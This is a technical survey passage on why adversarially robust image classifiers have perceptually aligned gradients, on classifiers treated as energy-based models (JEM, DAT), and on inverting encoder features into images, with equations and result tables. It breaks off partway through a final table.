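Ordinary classifiers may rely on patterns that are predictive but too faint for people to notice. If adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on them, a search can raise the classifier's score only by changing the picture in ways people can see.

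In a simple example from Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is drawn from N(ηy, 1) with a tiny η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy leads to a classifier that uses this average. If an adversary can shift every feature by 0.06, however, the mean becomes −0.03y and the classifier is almost always wrong. Such a shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses only this feature and is right 95% of the time.

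The two classifiers also have very different gradients. Imperceptible changes to 10,000 features can raise the first classifier's score, but raising the second's requires a noticeable change to the strong feature.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs contain such weak features. They picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, yet a classifier trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from traces of visible features in the alterations. In a stricter version, they chose the new class by a fixed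 rule, so that a classifier relying on visible features would give wrong answers on the test photographs, and the accuracy was still 43.7%.

They also worked out how robust training changes the gradient's direction in a simple case, with two classes distributed as N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ). The gradient of the best classifier's score is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose that μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The gradient is then proportional to (1, 10), so a search that follows it mostly changes the feature that barely differs between the classes. Robust training acts roughly like adding a constant to every variance. Adding 1 makes the gradient proportional to about (0.5, 0.1), which is much closer to the direction from one class to the other.

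This account is incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial examples that use no predictive pattern at all and seem to exploit flaws in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are, arguing that useful features should also support good representations outside supervised classification. Even if adversarial training removes every invisible pattern, it isn't obvious why following the remaining ones should produce something that looks like a natural image.

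### Gradients that follow the data

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on geometry. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At an image x on this surface, one can split any small change u into a part that runs along the surface and a part u_off at right angles to it. A classifier output f is off-manifold robust, with constant ρ₁, if

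average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ₁

where u is random normal noise. In other words, leaving the surface accounts for only a small part of the classifier's sensitivity. The gradient is aligned with the manifold, with constant ρ₂, if

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

where P keeps only the part along the surface. For a sense of scale, a gradient pointing in a random direction among 3,072 dimensions, near a surface of 128 dimensions, would have a ratio of about 0.96.

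Their Theorem 1 shows that the two properties are equivalent for very small noise, with ρ₁ = ρ₂. The proof uses the fact that, for small u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x)·u, whose average square is the noise variance times ‖∇f(x)‖². Using only u_off gives the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second average by the first turns one definition into the other. The theorem is nearly a restatement, but it is useful because it replaces a vague question about how gradients look with a measurable one about sensitivity to noise.

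Theorem 2 concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that computes the exact class probabilities. Its gradient is

∇ log p(y = i | x) = ∇ log p(x | y = i) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) ∇ log p(x | y = j)

Every term on the right is a score function of the data. Srinivas and colleagues assume that these scores point along the manifold, so the classifier's gradient does too.

The gradient is also zero for parts of the image that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs, and both appear against the same range of backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues call the animal the signal and the background the distractor. On the background pixels, the score function is the same for every class, say d(x). Since the class probabilities add up to one, the formula gives d(x) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) d(x) = 0 there. The perfect classifier therefore needs no model of backgrounds, and a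 search that follows its gradient cannot improve them. The class-conditional score is the sum of this gradient and ∇ log p(x), and a shared background affects only ∇ log p(x).

This fits with how much Santurkar and colleagues' method depends on its seeds, which have to supply whatever the classifier ignores. The division is less clear for ImageNet, because with 1,000 varied classes the background often helps to predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues accept that there may then be no distractor at all. One of Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifiers, trained to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and searching with it did not turn pictures of zebras into pictures of horses.

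Theorem 2 also doesn't fully explain generation. It describes the gradient at images that are already on the manifold, while the searches start from blurry seeds. It doesn't give a stopping point for the search either. In the earlier example with two classes on a line, the exact classifier's log-odds grow without bound, even though every point of the line counts as on the manifold.

### Why robust training might have this effect

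Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss makes it reduce sensitivity mainly to changes off the manifold. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart. No training image requires it to respond to changes off the manifold, so it can lose that sensitivity without increasing the classification loss. They support this explanation with experiments but don't prove it for neural networks.

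Researchers trained many CIFAR-10 classifiers with increasing robustness and used an autoencoder with 128-number codes to estimate the manifold. They measured how well the classifiers' gradients matched the score function of a diffusion model, using a similarity measure based on AlexNet's features.

- With little robust training, the classifiers were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
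- With a moderate amount, the off-manifold sensitivity fell while the sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. The gradients matched the score function best in this range.
- With too much, the classifiers also stopped responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients matched the score function less well again.

A separate test used images with the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit. A robust classifier was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. An ordinary classifier was also less sensitive to noise on the letter, but the difference was smaller.

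The two explanations partly conflict. The invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe occur in real photographs, so they should lie on the manifold. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the data lie on two flat sheets, and changes to the weak features run along them. The part of the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient that follows the sheets therefore consists of 10,000 faint changes, and the classifier is not robust. The disagreement may be partly about measurement, because an autoencoder with 128 numbers probably loses faint patterns and would then place them off the manifold even if they are predictive. Researchers have nonetheless used the geometric account. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives it as a reason for choosing robust networks.

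### Other routes to robustness

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier f by its average over noisy copies of the input:

f_σ(x) = average over ε of f(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is random noise, not the distance limit used above. They trained f on images with added noise, started from the same kind of class-specific seeds, and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. The pictures again resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a "solar dish" image contained several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered features across the image. So a classifier can yield recognisable pictures without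 being trained on adversarial examples. Averaging over noise probably helps, as random shifts do in feature visualisation, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values no longer raises the score.

Training classifiers to have meaningful gradients also makes them more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) showed this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* without training on any altered images. They added a term to the loss to reduce the angle between the classifier's gradient for each class and a target direction. They computed each target by subtracting a diffusion model's score for images in general from its score for that class, which by Bayes' rule gives the gradient of log p(y | x).

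| CIFAR-10 training method (ResNet-18) | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% |
| Aligned gradients, targets from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% |
| Aligned gradients, targets pointing to the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% |
| Adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% |

Giving the alignment term more weight made the classifiers more robust. Even a crude target, the average training image, removes much of the weakness (third row). The detail a diffusion model has learned about images helps, but most of the gain does not depend on it.

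### Starting from pure noise

Recent evidence shows how much the seeds contribute. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered uniform random noise until a classifier was 90% confident, and did this for 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They estimated that the resulting images span about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions for an ordinary classifier and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

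These numbers partly reflect the starting noise, because a search that barely moves returns images as varied as the ones it started from. How far the search moves is still informative. Very close to almost any noise image is another that an ordinary classifier confidently labels "cat", so the search ends without having to produce a recognisable picture. With a robust classifier, the search has to move much further.

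Even so, most of the images from robust classifiers looked like noise. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images produced nothing recognisable, while one that withstood attacks on 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. These were the classes for which its confident images spanned the fewest dimensions (between 80 and 140). Robust training removes many, but far from all, of the meaningless images that a classifier accepts. A seed that already has the colours and layout of its class helps the search avoid the rest.

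Later work has mostly combined robust classifiers with other ways of making images realistic. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when a robust classifier, trained on noisy inputs, replaces the ordinary one in classifier guidance. The diffusion model supplies the backgrounds and everything else the classifier ignores. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still uses robust classifiers for guidance, citing a finding that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Other work has extended robust training to encoders such as CLIP or, in the case of Dual Adversarial Training, to a network that both classifies and generates.

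## Does a classifier contain a probability model of its inputs?

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so the overall level of the logits can carry other information. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this level as a measure of how probable the input is, and called the result a Joint Energy-based Model (JEM).

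### From logits to a density

Let l_y(x) be the logit of class y for input x. JEM treats −l_y(x) as the energy of the pair (x, y), which gives

p(x, y) = exp(l_y(x)) / Z

where Z is the normalising constant over all inputs and classes. Adding up over the classes gives a density for the input alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(l_y(x)) / Z

The energy of an input is therefore E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(l_y(x)), so an input with at least one large logit has a low energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax formula for p(y | x), so the classifier's predictions stay the same. The gradient of E is as easy to compute as that of any logit.

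The construction works for any classifier, even one with random weights, so it cannot by itself show that the density is related to the data.

### Why classification does not fix the density

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit. The factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax formula, so the class probabilities and the cross-entropy stay the same, but the implied density is now proportional to exp(g(x)) times the old one. Nothing in classifier training favours one g over another. We can give the classifier any density q by choosing g(x) = log q(x) − log Σₖ exp(lₖ(x)). Two classifiers could therefore give the same class probabilities for every picture while one assigns high density to photographs and the other to random noise.

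The earlier example with two classes on a line shows this in numbers. Class A follows N(−1, 1), class B follows N(+1, 1), and the correct log-odds for B are 2x. A network with the logits x for B and −x for A gets every probability right. Its implied density is proportional to

eˣ + e⁻ˣ = 2 cosh x

which grows without limit in both directions. Its integral is infinite, so no constant Z can turn it into a probability density. The log densities of the two classes, −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2 (without a shared constant), also differ by 2x. If we use them as logits, the probabilities are the same as before, but the exponentials now add up to a proper mixture of two bell curves. The two sets of logits differ by g(x) = −(x² + 1)/2.

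| x | Probability of B (both networks) | 2 cosh x | Density of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 20 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 22,026 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Pixel values are bounded, so the integral is finite for images, but that doesn't make the density sensible. If we restrict x to the range from −10 to 10, a density proportional to 2 cosh x puts 63% of the probability within a distance of 1 from either end, where there are practically no data.

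### The densities that ordinary training leaves behind

Ordinary training could still happen to produce a reasonable g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) looked for evidence of this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They began by asking why logit gradients usually show any recognisable structure. Many methods use the gradient of a logit to make a heatmap that explains a classifier's answer, but adding g(x) to all logits can change this gradient arbitrarily without changing any answer. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an altered VGG19. Heatmaps computed from its logits were badly distorted, while those computed from its probabilities stayed the same.

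Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the implied density of each class might resemble the true one. One can test this without knowing Z, because Z cancels when one compares an image with a noisy copy of it:

p(x + noise | y) / p(x | y) = exp(l_y(x + noise) − l_y(x))

An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, assigned higher densities to noisy copies of the photographs than to the originals. Its implied density was therefore wrong even about the basic difference between a photograph and noise.

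They then changed the implied density on purpose. Score matching, an older method for fitting densities without Z, minimises

average over the data of [ trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖² ]

The trace adds up the curvature of the log density, so a negative value means the data lie near peaks. The other term keeps the slope small there. Srinivas and Fleuret added this objective to ordinary training, approximating the trace by comparing logits before and after adding noise. They also trained one network to make the trace larger, which worsens the density, and another with only a penalty on gradient length. They then ran an input search on each network, starting from random inputs, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

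| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Search images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With a penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With the trace made larger | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The four accuracies lie within six percentage points of each other, but the recognition rates range from 16% to 80%. We can therefore infer little about how well a network generates from how well it classifies. There is weaker evidence that density alignment causes the differences in recognition. The gradient penalty worked best, but it is only the second half of the score-matching objective and doesn't fit a density by itself, so smoother logits may be enough to explain the improvement. None of the images looked realistic, and recognition by a classifier is an imperfect test of them because patterns that fool one network often fool another.

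### Training the density as well

JEM removes the freedom in g by training the density along with the labels. The logarithm of the joint probability splits into two terms:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Raising the first is ordinary classifier training. For the second, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = −∂E(x)/∂θ + average over x′ drawn from the model of ∂E(x′)/∂θ

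The average comes from differentiating log Z. An update therefore lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. When the real and generated images have the same distribution, the two effects cancel on average. If the model assigns low energy to some kind of noise, sampling will eventually find that noise, and training will then raise its energy.

This needs samples from the model at every update, and JEM obtains them with Langevin dynamics, here written in terms of the energy and with η = α/2:

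x ← x − (α/2) ∇E(x) + √α ε

We can check how the gradient and the noise balance by taking x to be a single number with energy E(x) = x²/2, the energy of a standard normal distribution. If x has variance v, its variance after one step is (1 − α/2)²v + α. The variance stops changing when v = 1/(1 − α/4), which approaches the correct value of 1 as the steps get smaller. Small steps give accurate samples but take a long time to turn noise into a picture.

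Grathwohl and colleagues moved x by the full gradient, which corresponds to α = 2 and calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they used a standard deviation of only 0.01. They explain that with the correct ratio, the noise overwhelms the gradient at any useful step size. In the one-number example, their settings would produce samples with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, very close to the mode. Their procedure is therefore closer to an input search with a little added noise than to true sampling.

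They also avoided starting from noise each time. A replay buffer stores 10,000 images from earlier rounds, and each new run starts from one of them with 95% probability and from uniform noise otherwise. One round of training consists of these steps:

1. Compute the cross-entropy for a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Take images from the buffer and apply 20 Langevin steps to them.
3. Compute the difference in energy between the photographs and these images.
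4. Update the weights using the sum of both losses, and put the images back in the buffer.

Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as a complete update of an ordinary classifier. Without the buffer, training needed at least 80 steps per update to be reasonably stable.

### How good the joint model was

On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same network trained only to classify. Its FID was 38.4. Glow, used as both a classifier and a generator, had reached 67.6% accuracy and an FID of 48.9. SNGAN, a GAN from 2018, had an FID of 25.5 but could not classify, and EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, later reached 1.79. JEM therefore gained some ability to generate images while losing little accuracy. Its Inception Score of 8.76 is somewhat inflated, because Grathwohl and colleagues computed it on the tenth of the samples that the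 model classified most confidently.

The density training changed what an input search finds. One experiment started from noise and searched for an image that each of three networks would classify as "car" with more than 90% confidence. For the ordinary classifier, the search found shapeless noise, and for a robust classifier it found an image with some structure that was still unrealistic. For JEM, the network with density training, it found images containing parts of cars.

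JEM's density was a better measure of which inputs are plausible than Glow's, but still a poor one. One test is how often a random CIFAR-10 photograph gets a higher density than a random photograph of a house number. Guessing would give 50%. Glow scored 5%, because it usually gave the house number the higher density, and JEM scored 67%. An ordinary classifier's top class probability was higher for the CIFAR-10 photograph 93% of the time, so for this purpose the density was not worth the extra effort.

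The 100 generated images to which the model gave the highest density all showed cars, and the highest-density images within each class had white backgrounds. This may be another case of simple images getting the highest density. Images that had spent little time in the buffer almost always showed frogs, while old ones almost always showed cars. This suggests a fault in the sampling, because a correct sampler would not link an image's subject to its time in the buffer.

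### The replication

Grathwohl and colleagues report that their training runs regularly diverged and that they had to restart them with other settings. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40 Langevin steps per update. One of two standard runs reached 92.88% accuracy and an FID of 44.46, and the other reached 92.45% and 45.02. The accuracy almost exactly matches the original result, but the image quality is somewhat worse.

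All four of his runs, including two with a modified sampler, broke down between epochs 115 and 132 of the planned 150. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Within a single epoch, the loss grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In the two runs with records of that epoch, test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%, and the energy of the generated images rose by nearly 40 while that of the real photographs barely changed. This fits an earlier explanation by Grathwohl and colleagues, that one bad image from the buffer produces an enormous gradient. Knopov did not keep the records that could identify such an image, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

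The density's ability to recognise unfamiliar data was also unstable. In one standard run, the comparison with house numbers gave 42% at epoch 45, 56% at epoch 65, 42% at epoch 85 and 57% at epoch 105. In the other, it rose from 35% to 61%. The two runs differed only in their random seed, and accuracy stayed at about 90% or above throughout, so the quality of the density can't be judged from the accuracy or the training recipe. The original 67% is weak evidence because it came from a single run.

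Knopov's results also show how much the buffer contributes. When he generated images from fresh noise with 1,000 steps, the FID was 52.9, worse than the 44.46 for images from the same network's buffer. Grathwohl and colleagues had treated the two kinds of sample as equivalent. Some of the buffer's quality apparently comes from images that have been through many rounds of training, and the final network cannot fully reproduce that quality from fresh noise.

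Researchers have since made JEMs more stable. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek (2023) balanced the influence of real and generated examples, and the resulting model generated convincing speech. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports that JEM had the sharpest energy landscape of the models compared, with the most abrupt changes in energy. Its method, SADA-JEM, smooths the landscape and leaves distorted copies of the training images out of the density term. SADA-JEM reached 95.5% accuracy and an FID of 9.41 on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of this work concerns images, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that little is known about how JEMs handle tabular data.

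### Replacing the sampler with an attack

Adversarial training resembles JEM's training because it also searches for inputs and then corrects the network's response to them. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using the energies their networks assign to images. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, an adversarial change that people can hardly see altered an image's energy by 10.2 on average, which corresponds to changing its density by a factor of more than 20,000. The average was 5.9 for JEM and 1.5 for an adversarially trained network. However, JEM brought the energies of generated and real images closer together. They concluded that a model should keep both energy differences small.

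Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, combined the two ideas in a method called Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), which they scaled to ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. It starts from a robust classifier and continues training with two losses. Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the usual adversarial training loss for a labelled photograph.
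2. Take an unrelated photograph, pick a class at random, and change the photograph over many gradient steps to raise the logit of that class. The steps have a fixed length, with no added noise and no limit on the total change.
3. Compute the energy E of this altered photograph and of a real training image. Train the network to tell them apart, using σ(−E) as the probability that an image is real, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
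4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

The loss in the third step is

L = −log σ(−E(real)) − log(1 − σ(−E(altered)))

A GAN trains its discriminator with the same kind of loss, but DAT creates its fakes by following the classifier's own gradients instead of using a generator. The loss also helps stabilize training. JEM pushes the energies of real and generated images apart with constant force, however far apart they already are. In DAT, the force on a real image is proportional to 1 − σ(−E) and the force on an altered one to σ(−E), so both fade once the network separates the images confidently. Robust training also helps by limiting how steeply the logits can change. Repeated runs with robust training on three datasets never diverged, but the gradients exploded when Yin and colleagues replaced it with ordinary classifier training.

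To generate a picture, one takes a photograph from Open Images, a large public collection, and changes its pixels to raise the logit of the desired class. The model with the best FID does this in 36 steps of length 8. If all the steps pointed the same way, they could change every pixel value by about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result need not keep much of the original photograph.

| Model on ImageNet, 256 by 256 pixels | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
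|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50, DAT with up to 15 search steps in training | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50, DAT with up to 30 steps | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training only | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| ConvNeXt-L, DAT with up to 110 steps | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

An FID of 3.29 is slightly better than the 3.60 of LDM-4-G, a widely known diffusion model from 2022, although other specialised generators score below 2. Unlike Wang and Torr's classifier-based results, it comes from a search that doesn't use Inception features. The high Inception Score of 310 is less informative because the search raises a classifier's confidence, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge.

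The increase in accuracy under attack from 33% to 56% is not a fair measure of what DAT adds, because the original ConvNeXt-L was trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, whereas the test limits the total length of the change. When Yin and colleagues used the per-pixel limit for both training and testing, DAT slightly lowered accuracy under attack, from 59.40% to 57.94%.

The FID of 44.46 describes unaltered photographs from Open Images, because the number of search steps was chosen to give the best result for each model, and for this model it was zero. The photographs were closer to ImageNet than anything the search could make from them with that classifier. For ResNet-50, in contrast, searching the robust classifier already gave an FID of 15.12, and DAT more than halved it. The added loss clearly accounts for much of the image quality, and the robust classifier's contribution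 varies from one network to another.

Real photographs also give the search a better start than noise. When Yin and colleagues trained and sampled starting from pure noise on CIFAR-10, the FID was 11.98, worse than the 7.57 they got with photographs. The images were still recognisable, so photographs help but aren't essential for images of that size. Yin and colleagues did not try the noise version on ImageNet.

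Better generation did not consistently bring better-calibrated probabilities either. Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM's confidence on CIFAR-100 matched its accuracy almost perfectly. With DAT, the match improved on CIFAR-10 but worsened on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 9% to 15% when training used up to 15 search steps, and to 25% when it used up to 30.

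### Learning the support instead of the density

DAT generates far better pictures than JEM, but in theory it learns less about their probability. Yin and colleagues show that an ideal version of DAT learns only the support of the data, the set of inputs that can occur, not how often each occurs.

Their argument assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and a search that always finds the lowest energy. Suppose some region of real images had lower energy than the rest. The search would end there every time, and training would raise the energy of that region until it had no advantage. The process stops when the energy is the same over the whole support and no lower anywhere else. At that point the network cannot tell real images from altered ones, so σ(−E) = ½ and E = 0. By the definition of E, this means

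Σ_y exp(l_y(x)) = 1

for every possible real image. Since the classification loss makes the class probabilities correct, each logit must equal log p(y | x). The training has fixed the free function g(x) after all, but at a value that makes the implied density flat across the support.

In the example of two classes on a line, the support is the entire line, because a normal distribution gives every number some density. An ideal DAT classifier would therefore assign x = 10 the same energy as x = 1. The original JEM objective, if it could be carried out exactly, would instead recover the mixture in the table.

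Such a model can still produce varied and realistic pictures because real searches take a limited number of steps and don't reach the lowest energy, so different starting photographs lead to different results. Yin and colleagues argue that the search therefore acts like a sampler in practice. But it adds no noise, so all the variety comes from the starting photographs and the choice of class. For their evaluation, they generated the same number of images for every class, which set class proportions that the energy doesn't contain. When they lowered E(x) without choosing a class, the FID on CIFAR-10 worsened from 9.07 to 20.57. The results are strong evidence that a classifier can learn to recognise and produce plausible images, but not that it learns how common they are.

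A diffusion model avoids much of this trouble because it learns the score function without drawing samples during training. EGC, a 2023 model that combines this kind of training with a classifier, reached 78.9% accuracy and an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet. Its accuracy under attack was only 13.56%, so learning a score function does not by itself make a classifier robust.

### Which mixture comes closest to human vision?

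JEMs also allow a controlled comparison between learning to classify and learning a density. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 JEMs that differ only in the relative weight of the two objectives. A weight of 0 means training only on labels, and a weight of 1 means training only on the density. They rescaled the density term so that both gradients had the same length, since otherwise one could overwhelm the other.

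They compared the models with people on six tests, and the best match was always at an intermediate weight. The best weight was about 0.3 for the parts of an image that people find useful in recognising an object, about 0.8 for the way people disagree about ambiguous pictures, and near 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four tests. One of those four tests used people's judgements of how glossy a surface is. An earlier study had found that a generative model matched these judgements better than a classifier, and had attributed this to the generative training. When the architecture was held fixed, training only on labels gave a better match than training only on the density, and an equal mixture gave a better match than either.

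The density term also made the models rely less on texture and more on shape. When a picture combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, the best mixed models classified it by its outline in almost 70% of cases, compared with about 96% for people. Applying Langevin steps to the picture before classifying it strengthened this tendency in models with a weight of at least 0.3.

The purely generative model is weak partly because it never learns labels, and some of the tests require it to name objects. The purely discriminative model's weakness is more informative. The ImageNet models also worked on a pretrained autoencoder's codes instead of pixels. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested the encoder alone, and it matched people less well than the mixed models, so the codes don't explain the whole result.

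### A generator from the weights alone

The methods so far treat the classifier as a function of its input, and either train it further on data or search it. In *Generator Born from Classifier*, Yu and Wang (2023) instead looked for traces of the training data in the classifier's weights. Their method trains a new generator from a finished classifier without using any images.

It relies on a result about networks that gradient descent has trained until they fit their data perfectly. Under certain conditions, the weights end up pointing in the direction of a weighted sum over the training examples:

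θ ∝ Σᵢ Σ_{k≠yᵢ} λᵢₖ ∇_θ [ l_{yᵢ}(xᵢ) − lₖ(xᵢ) ], with every λᵢₖ ≥ 0

Each bracket is the correct class's score minus another class's score. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of this difference with respect to the weights is the input or its negative, so the weights are a weighted sum of training images. Yu and Wang train the generator to produce images that satisfy the equation for the given θ, so these images could have been the training examples that produced those weights.

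This uses information that the logit-shift argument doesn't cover, since that argument concerns only what the classifier's answers determine. But the sum is a poor record of the data distribution, because the λᵢₖ are zero for all examples except those with the smallest lead, which lie closest to the boundary between classes. Many different sets of images could also add up to the same weights, so a generator could satisfy the equation without recovering the original images.

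## How much of a picture can be recovered from an encoder's code?

An encoder's training may not require its codes to keep much detail. One way to find out what a code keeps is to turn it back into a picture. This is called feature inversion, and there are two methods for doing it.

One is an input search with a different goal. Instead of raising a logit, it looks for a picture x whose code matches a given code φ₀:

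minimise over x: ‖Φ(x) − φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here Φ is the encoder, and R is a penalty for implausible pictures. The other method is to train a decoder f on many photographs and their codes:

minimise over f: average of ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

The search only has to find a picture with the right code, even if it looks nothing like the original, whereas the decoder has to produce a picture that is close to the original pixel by pixel, whatever its code.

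### Searching for a picture with the right code

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for pictures that matched the output of each layer of a network closely modelled on AlexNet. They started from random noise and penalised extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. For the convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, the search produced faithful photographs that were fuzzier for deeper layers. For the next layers, which hold 4,096 numbers each, it produced parts similar but not identical to those in the original. For the deepest layers, including the 1,000 logits, a search based on a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos or parts of them, in different places and sizes.

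The codes matched well throughout. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the remaining error as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. For the logits, the error was 8.5%. Making the smoothness penalty 100 times weaker reduced it to 5.3%, but the resulting pictures barely resembled natural images.

*Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2016) reports the same conflict with FaceNet, a face recognition network that reduces a photograph to 128 numbers. A stronger smoothness penalty moved the result's code further from the target but made the person easier to recognise. To get a whole face in a definite pose, Zhmoginov and Sandler also pulled the network's inner features towards those of a guiding image, such as a cartoon or an average face. The search often produced many fragments of faces when this term had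 too little weight, and nearly reproduced the guiding image when it had too much. If the guiding image showed someone of a different gender or nationality from the target, the result could resemble the guiding image and take only some features from the target.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Decoding took about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 seconds for the search. The pictures from the deeper layers were blurry, because the decoder with the lowest squared error returns the average of all pictures that share a code:

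f(φ) = average of x over all pictures with Φ(x) = φ

Suppose a code records that a picture has black and white stripes, but not which of two equally likely positions they are in, where swapping black and white turns one into the other. With black as 0 and white as 1, a decoder that picks one position has an average squared error of 0.5 per pixel, since it is wrong half the time. A uniformly mid-grey picture has an error of 0.25, so training pushes the decoder towards grey.

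Even from the logits, the decoders recovered colours and the rough positions of large objects, which the search had lost. Much of this information was in the smaller logits. Removing the five largest logits degraded the reconstruction less than removing all the others. In the first 4,096-number layer, nearly all the information lay in which numbers were zero, and the exact values of the rest hardly mattered.

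A decoder can also fill in what a code lacks, so Dosovitskiy and Brox checked where the colours came from. They changed the colour of a red apple in a photograph to green and blue, and the decoder recovered the colour accurately from the logits, so the code must have contained that information. They also trained decoders for older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures. These decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, left some people grey, and occasionally chose the wrong colour. Because the descriptors contained no colour, the decoders must have inferred it from the content of the picture and what they had learned about photographs.

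In another comparison, they trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's, which turned the pair into an autoencoder. Reconstructions from the deeper layers improved greatly, and those from the last convolutional layer became almost perfect. The architecture was the same, so the improvement gives an estimate of how much information AlexNet loses because it was trained only to classify.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) reduced the blur by adding two terms to the pixel error. One compares the features that a fixed network computes for the reconstruction and for the original. The other is a GAN loss, which rewards the decoder for realistic pictures. The table gives errors for AlexNet's first 4,096-number layer, as a percentage of the error of a randomly chosen photograph.

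| Method | Error in pixels | Error in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Search with hand-made penalties | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error only | 46% | 79% |
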